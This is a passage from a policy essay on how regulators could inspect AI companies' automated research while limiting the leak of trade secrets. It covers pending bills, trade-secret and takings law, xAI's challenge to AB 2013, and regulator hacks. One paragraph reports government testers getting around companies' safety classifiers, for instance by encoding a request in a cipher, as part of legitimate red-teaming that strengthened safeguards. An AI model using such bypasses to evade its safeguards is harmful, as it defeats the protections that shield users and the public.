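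The bill has not advanced far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. The first version would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November but has not yet published the full text. Under the outline, stricter state laws would survive. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

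The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses automated research more directly. It would require reports on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The agent in the imagined night did almost all the research, but only after a researcher asked it a question. If "unprompted" means that nobody gave the model the task, the company might not have to report the agent. The bill seems to have made no reported progress since June, and it too will lapse when this Congress ends.

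Until Congress passes something like these bills, federal agencies have to rely on voluntary agreements and their general powers. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices.

### How federal law protects what agencies hold

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, and much other confidential business information, without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses the job. A company can't sue under the Act, but it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing its documents. The Act would cover an inspector employed by CAISI, but it generally doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators such as METR's staff, who are bound mainly by their agreements and ordinary trade secret law.

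The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts mostly asked whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

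This particularly helps AI companies protect coarse records. A company might struggle to prove that a competitor could exploit its permission list, but it could easily show that it had never published the list. If the regulator also promised secrecy, the list would very probably qualify. Figures a company had already published, such as OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, would not. Exemption 4 covers only information that an agency obtained from somebody else, so an inspector's own conclusions might not qualify unless they revealed what the company had supplied.

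None of these exemptions lets an agency withhold documents from Congress. That may soon matter. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and a committee that wanted to embarrass a company might request the regulator's files on it.

### When publication counts as a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and the agency could use such data when it considered competitors' products. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) explains that the agency had to pay for this use, at least for data it received while the law promised secrecy.

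Courts use two tests to decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking. A regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value is a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep it, and what kind of government action was involved. Few takings cases involve trade secrets, and Musser knows of only one in which a court struck down a whole law for taking them, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test the law had failed.

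Publishing the detail "from 8 to 20 per cent, in the last tenth" would immediately end its protection as a trade secret. If a company showed it only to an inspector bound to secrecy, it would remain secret and keep its value, so the company would have a much weaker claim under the Takings Clause. The clause is therefore a greater threat to laws that require public disclosure than to confidential inspection.

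Musser suggests that a law could avoid promising permanent secrecy, which would give companies less reason to expect it. Scholars disagree about whether this would be enough. Leaving out the promise would be a poor choice for an inspectorate, because employees will say less to an inspector who might publish their answers, and because under *Argus Leader* a promise of secrecy helps in refusing requests from the public. Musser also recommends a procedure for claiming compensation, such as the arbitration that the Court accepted in *Monsanto*. An arbitrator would have to put a price on the secret, and for algorithmic methods that price could easily be several times too high or too low.

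### xAI's challenge to California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing these arguments against another California law, AB 2013. This law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on at least twelve topics, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, any cleaning, and whether the data includes AI-generated material. It has no inspectors, and it does not expressly ask for the share of each kind of data in the mix. But a competitor could estimate the shares if a company gave a separate size for every dataset.

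xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment and is too vague. In its words, as quoted by Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the law "hands competitors a roadmap". The next day it published a summary that, by its own account, revealed no secrets.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets might be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. For example, xAI had not said that it used any dataset its competitors lacked, or that it cleaned its data in an unusual way. A company that claims a trade secret has to describe it precisely enough for a court to distinguish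 it from common knowledge in the industry. Regulators could require the same of a company that asks an inspector not to read a document.

Other developers' behaviour also weakens xAI's case. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without suing, so xAI would probably have to show that its summary would reveal more than theirs. The one point he finds in xAI's favour is that the law applies to models released since January 2022, before the state passed it, so xAI could not have planned for it. SB 53 is less exposed to a takings claim because it permits redactions and sends the more sensitive reports only to the government.

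The free speech argument may be more dangerous for regulators. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win before the law could be suspended. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

xAI appealed, and three judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. They seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. Even a complete victory for California would settle little about inspections, because AB 2013 concerns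 what companies must tell the public.

### When the regulator leaks

Legal duties of confidentiality do not stop hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies could send test filings to check that the system would accept their documents, and some of these contained real, unpublished results. The hackers copied these filings and passed them to traders.

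According to US prosecutors, a company's test filing reached the SEC's servers at 3:32 pm on 19 May 2016, and the intruders had copied it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. At 4:02, the company announced that it expected record earnings. The trader sold the shares over the following day for a profit of more than $270,000. In its own case, the SEC said the group had traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million, an average of about $26,000 per announcement.

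The SEC had found and fixed the weakness in 2016, but learned only in August 2017 that somebody might have traded on the stolen information. It told the public the next month. Trading firms had raised similar fears about the CFTC's plan to read their source code.

Unpublished earnings lose their value within minutes or hours, while a new training method could be useful to a competitor for months. Share purchases leave records that investigators can match to the time of a theft. A foreign laboratory that changed its data mix after reading a stolen file would leave no comparable trail, so a regulator might never learn that it had caused a leak.

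Other agencies have lost sensitive material too. In 2020, hackers stole documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, and some later appeared online, partly altered. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the email of the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department now includes CAISI. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, disclosed that intruders had been able to access its officials' email for more than a year. Some large banks reportedly responded by sending the agency less information electronically, which made supervision harder.

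Insiders also leak information. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax authority, copied the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and gave them to journalists. He went to prison, but only after the records had become public.

These cases show that regulators can lose very sensitive information, but not how likely they are to lose any one file, because nobody counts the agencies that kept their secrets and some thefts go unnoticed. Under current laws, a thief who stole SB 53 summaries might learn which safeguards a company considered weak. Full Annex XI documentation for several models could reveal a good part of how the companies had trained them.

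The SEC did not need real earnings to test whether a document was formatted correctly. An AI regulator could likewise avoid collecting details it has no use for, and delete old records. The EU already requires its authorities to delete data they no longer need, but the California Legislature set no deadline for the Office of Emergency Services to delete the summaries it receives.

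## Do secrecy concerns justify weaker detection?

Agencies sometimes lose the secrets they hold, so giving inspectors wider access is risky even when the law protects what they read. Whether that risk justifies catching fewer violations depends on what could leak, who the inspectors are and how much harm an undetected violation could do.

### Three objections and three kinds of inspector

People who object to giving inspectors access may worry about a company's profits, their country's lead over other countries, or attackers who could use what inspectors learn. How serious each worry is depends on who the inspectors are.

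| Objection | Domestic agency | Private auditor | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial loss | Inspectors later work for competitors, or hackers steal the files | Auditors carry ideas from one client to another | The state passes methods to its own companies |
| Loss of the national lead | Foreign spies reach the agency | Foreign spies reach the auditor | The inspection itself hands over the knowledge |
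| Security weaknesses | The agency can help repair them, but its files attract hackers | The auditor can help repair them, but may have weak defences of its own | The state may keep a weakness quiet and use it |

The commercial objection is fairly weak against a domestic agency, which sells no models. If 3,000 employees can read a company's internal discussions, six inspectors with the same access add only 0.2 per cent to the number of people who could leak them. The risk rises by more than that, because an employee may follow one team's work while an inspector sees every team's, perhaps at several competing companies. The problem is worse with private auditors, who make a living by serving several clients. A regulator could forbid inspectors to work for a competitor for a year, three times the four-month lead that Epoch AI measured.

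A domestic inspection endangers the national lead only if foreign spies learn something from it that they could not have learned from the company. The same government can also help the company protect its secrets. IFP wants the FBI, the NSA and the CIA to help AI companies compartmentalize sensitive information, watch for intruders and mislead foreign spies. If that help prevented more leaks than the inspectors caused, the secrets would be safer than before.

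Some arguments about the national lead are objections to having a limit at all. IFP thinks the US could perhaps enforce a domestic limit today through the threat of legal action, but warns that acting alone may put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Any such disadvantage would exist even if inspectors leaked nothing, so weaker inspection would reduce it only by letting companies break the limit.

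When rival states agree to inspect each other, both accept that they will lose some secrets, but the country that is ahead loses more.

Inspectors from a friendly government and from a rival state would differ most in how they handle security weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the classifiers that guard their models. The testers found ways around them, such as hiding a request in a cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A rival state's inspector who found the same flaw would have a reason to keep it secret. AI Frontiers suggests that if the US or China refused inspection, the other country could slow it down by poisoning its training data or attacking its GPUs. If an inspection agreement collapsed, inspectors who had spent a year in the other country's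 laboratories would know a good deal about how to do this.

### What the companies say

The fullest industry statement on inspection-type reporting is a letter about California's SB 53 from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints it. The groups objected to sending the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, because criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries. "Without ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe". They also thought that letting companies redact secrets, with reasons, protects those secrets less well than not asking for them at all.

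Hackers can't steal a file that an agency never collected, but without such files the state couldn't tell a careful company from a careless one. The letter also cites a warning by the governor's expert group about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. In the quoted passage, the group recommends disclosing them carefully, first to those who can fix them, and accepts that general details about risks can be public. A confidential summary for one office seems compatible with that advice.

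Legislators went well beyond protecting secrets when they changed SB 53 to win over its opponents. They moved the assessments of internal use from public documents to confidential summaries, which does protect secrets. But they also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors, from the whistleblower protections. A smaller fine does not protect secrets. Anyone weighing a secrecy objection should ask whether the proposed concession would hide a secret, or would only lower the penalty for a violation or make it harder to discover.

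xAI makes the property argument most forcefully, in its lawsuit against California's training data law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that the complaint puts the value of the confidential information at billions of dollars. In a later motion, xAI stressed the time and money that developers spend on finding good data, and said that enforcing the law would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

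California's attorney general replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). A trade secret remains secret if it is shown only to an inspector who keeps it confidential, so xAI's argument counts against inspection only to the extent that inspectors leak secrets.

### How much access researchers would give

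AI Frontiers would accept the most exposure of secrets. It argues for letting American and Chinese inspectors into each other's laboratories, largely because they could start now. Tools that could verify a slowdown without exposing secrets are not yet robust enough to stop a determined government from cheating, and may need years of work. The two countries could use the time gained through inspections to develop better tools. AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

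Warhead inspection is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas an inspector who reads a laboratory's code and work logs learns how to build its model. This difference wouldn't matter if a rival were going to steal the secrets anyway, but nobody has measured how much states already steal.

IFP wants information mainly so that governments make better decisions. It fears that if automated research causes a scare, politicians who know little about it will turn to crude measures such as a ban on data centres. On this view, a company that publishes how it uses AI in research protects itself as well as the public. IFP nevertheless opposes a legal duty to publish research metrics, and would limit public mandates to how companies manage risk. This fits its preference for policies that impose little burden if the risks prove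 small and that create no regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

However, a company that publishes voluntarily gives its competitors useful information and may get nothing in return. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it argued that without a legal requirement, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company breaking a limit would have even less reason to volunteer the evidence.

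Charnock and colleagues would give summaries to the public and details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They expect this confidentiality to make companies more open. They also fear that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, since the companies might have to disclose what they found. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published statements form a written record that regulators can later use against them.

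But a written record deters lying only if somebody can find out the truth. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company's reports are hard to confirm without access to its internal models and the systems around them. Their proposal specifies who should read the reports but still needs a way to check them, so they call for stronger outside oversight.

Chan and colleagues ask only for confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry totals. Before there is any rule to enforce, governments could use these reports to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement and where to set thresholds. Companies could report a trend without having to prove that they had followed a rule. The proposal is a good way to prepare a rule, but it would work poorly for enforcement because industry totals don't identify a company that breaks a limit.

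### When is more access worth it?

A simple rule can make the trade-off explicit. More access is worthwhile if

$$p \times \Delta d \times H > q \times L$$

where $p$ is the probability that a company is in breach, $\Delta d$ is how much more likely inspectors are to detect a breach with the extra access, and $H$ is the harm they avert by detecting it. On the other side, $q$ is the probability that the extra access causes a leak, and $L$ is what the leak costs. All the figures have to cover the same period, for example a year.

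Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a company is in breach. Inspectors with coarse records would detect half of all breaches, and inspectors who can also read transcripts and code would detect 80 per cent. The extra access carries a 5 per cent chance of a leak that costs $2 billion. Its expected cost is therefore $100 million, and it breaks even when

$$H = \frac{0.05 \times \$2\text{ billion}}{0.05 \times 0.30} \approx \$6.7\text{ billion}$$

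All these inputs are invented. Changing one at a time gives very different answers.

| Change to the example | Harm at which more access breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | $6.7 billion |
| The chance of a breach is 1 per cent | $33 billion |
| Access raises detection only to 55 per cent | $40 billion |
| The chance of a leak is 1 per cent | $1.3 billion |
| The chance of a leak is 20 per cent | $27 billion |
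| The leak costs $20 million | $67 million |

The last row roughly represents a leak of only the data mix from the imagined night, assuming its owner loses as much as a competitor about to spend $1 billion on training would gain. The third row shows why a regulator should first find out how many breaches coarse records can catch. If they already catch most, reading the research adds little, and even a small risk of a leak may outweigh that benefit.

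SB 53 counts $1 billion of damage from one incident as catastrophic. In the original example, even a breach certain to cause that much damage would not justify the extra access. Most breaches would presumably cause no catastrophe. If one in a hundred did, $H$ would be a hundredth of the catastrophe's cost, and the catastrophe would have to cost about $670 billion for access to break even. Access also averts less harm if inspectors discover the breach after the company has finished the model and can no longer undo the damage.

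Much of the argument about secrecy is about how dangerous a breach would be. People who think automated research could kill everyone will put $H$ so high that almost any improvement in detection justifies almost any leak, while those who expect it mainly to produce better software sooner will put $H$ near zero.

The rule also shows that AI Frontiers' argument depends on how likely the rival state is to steal the secret anyway and how much the secret is worth. Suppose whole-lab inspection raises detection from 50 to 90 per cent, but leaves a 90 per cent chance that the rival state gets a secret worth $2 billion. If the state had an 80 per cent chance of stealing it without inspection, inspection adds only 10 percentage points and breaks even at $10 billion of harm. If the state had only a 20 per cent chance, inspection adds 70 points and the break-even harm rises to $70 billion. A country's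 lead may also be worth far more than $2 billion.

Companies and the public will also weigh the costs and benefits differently. The company bears most of the $100 million expected cost, while most of the benefit of averting a disaster goes to other people, so the company can sincerely oppose an inspection that is worthwhile for society. But if a domestic competitor gets the secret, it gains part of what the company loses, so the country loses less than $2 billion.

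### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is deterrence. Scher notes that people and companies obey prohibitions partly because they fear detection and punishment. If better access reduced the chance of a breach from 5 to 3 per cent, the chance of an undetected breach would fall from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent, and the break-even point would drop from $6.7 billion to about $5.3 billion. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would reduce work on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, but if it is roughly right, most of the benefit of inspection would come from deterring research. An inspectorate that deterred most breaches would find few, so it might look like a waste of money.

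Racing between companies can be a reason for or against giving inspectors access. A company that believes its competitors are cheating has a reason to cheat too, and reliable inspection can reassure it. But a leaked method helps competitors move faster, and it could also help a project hidden from inspectors. Scher includes keeping algorithms and data secure among the measures that would support a ban, because outsiders would then have to use public methods, which are perhaps several months behind the frontier. Supporters of a strict limit should therefore worry about leaks too, even if they don't care about the companies' profits.

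The calculation also leaves out incentives to innovate. A company that expects to lose its discoveries may spend less on making them. Someone who wants slower progress in capabilities might welcome that, but the company may also spend less on methods that make models cheaper or safer. Its researchers might respond to inspection by writing less down, which would make the next inspection less effective.

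Finally, governments can misuse access without leaking anything. Scher warns that some ways of checking research could serve political repression or excessive surveillance. A ministry that can read every message in a laboratory might use them against a critic who works there. Limiting access reduces this risk, however valuable the recipes are.

### Choosing a rule that needs fewer secrets

Lawmakers can also avoid much of the trade-off by choosing a rule that regulators can check with coarse records, such as an agent cap or an approval rule. AI Frontiers mentions a physical version, in which companies could modify certain data centres so that they can run finished models but not do pre-training. Inspectors could check the machines without knowing the training recipe. Scher considers allowing chips to run only models on an approved list. Regulators would not need to read the research for this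 either, but the chips would have to prove which model they were running, and similar technology for preventing the copying of films and music has a poor record.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a content ban covers all the research that lawmakers consider dangerous, and that inspectors catch 20 per cent of breaches from coarse records and 60 per cent with content-level access. An approval rule for large training runs covers only 60 per cent of the dangerous research, but inspectors catch 80 per cent of its breaches from coarse records. They therefore catch 48 per cent of all the dangerous research without reading any of it, compared with 20 per cent under the content ban using coarse records.

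With the same 5 per cent chance each of a breach and a leak, and the same $2 billion loss, adding content-level access to the ban breaks even at $5 billion of harm. But compared with the approval rule, access improves detection by only 12 percentage points, which raises the break-even point to about $17 billion. Comparing a content ban with and without access therefore exaggerates the case for access if a more easily checked rule is available.

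The approval rule doesn't cover 40 per cent of dangerous research, and companies may shift more of their work outside it. If they moved half of the covered research into runs too small to need approval, inspectors would catch only 24 per cent of all dangerous research, hardly more than under the content ban with coarse records. A lower threshold would bring some of these runs back under the rule, but people would have more requests to review, and more of those people would probably approve requests without reading them.

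A simple rule such as an agent cap also restricts safety research unless lawmakers exempt it, and enforcing that exemption would again require reading content. IFP wants any intervention to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, but an agent cap can't single out those activities.
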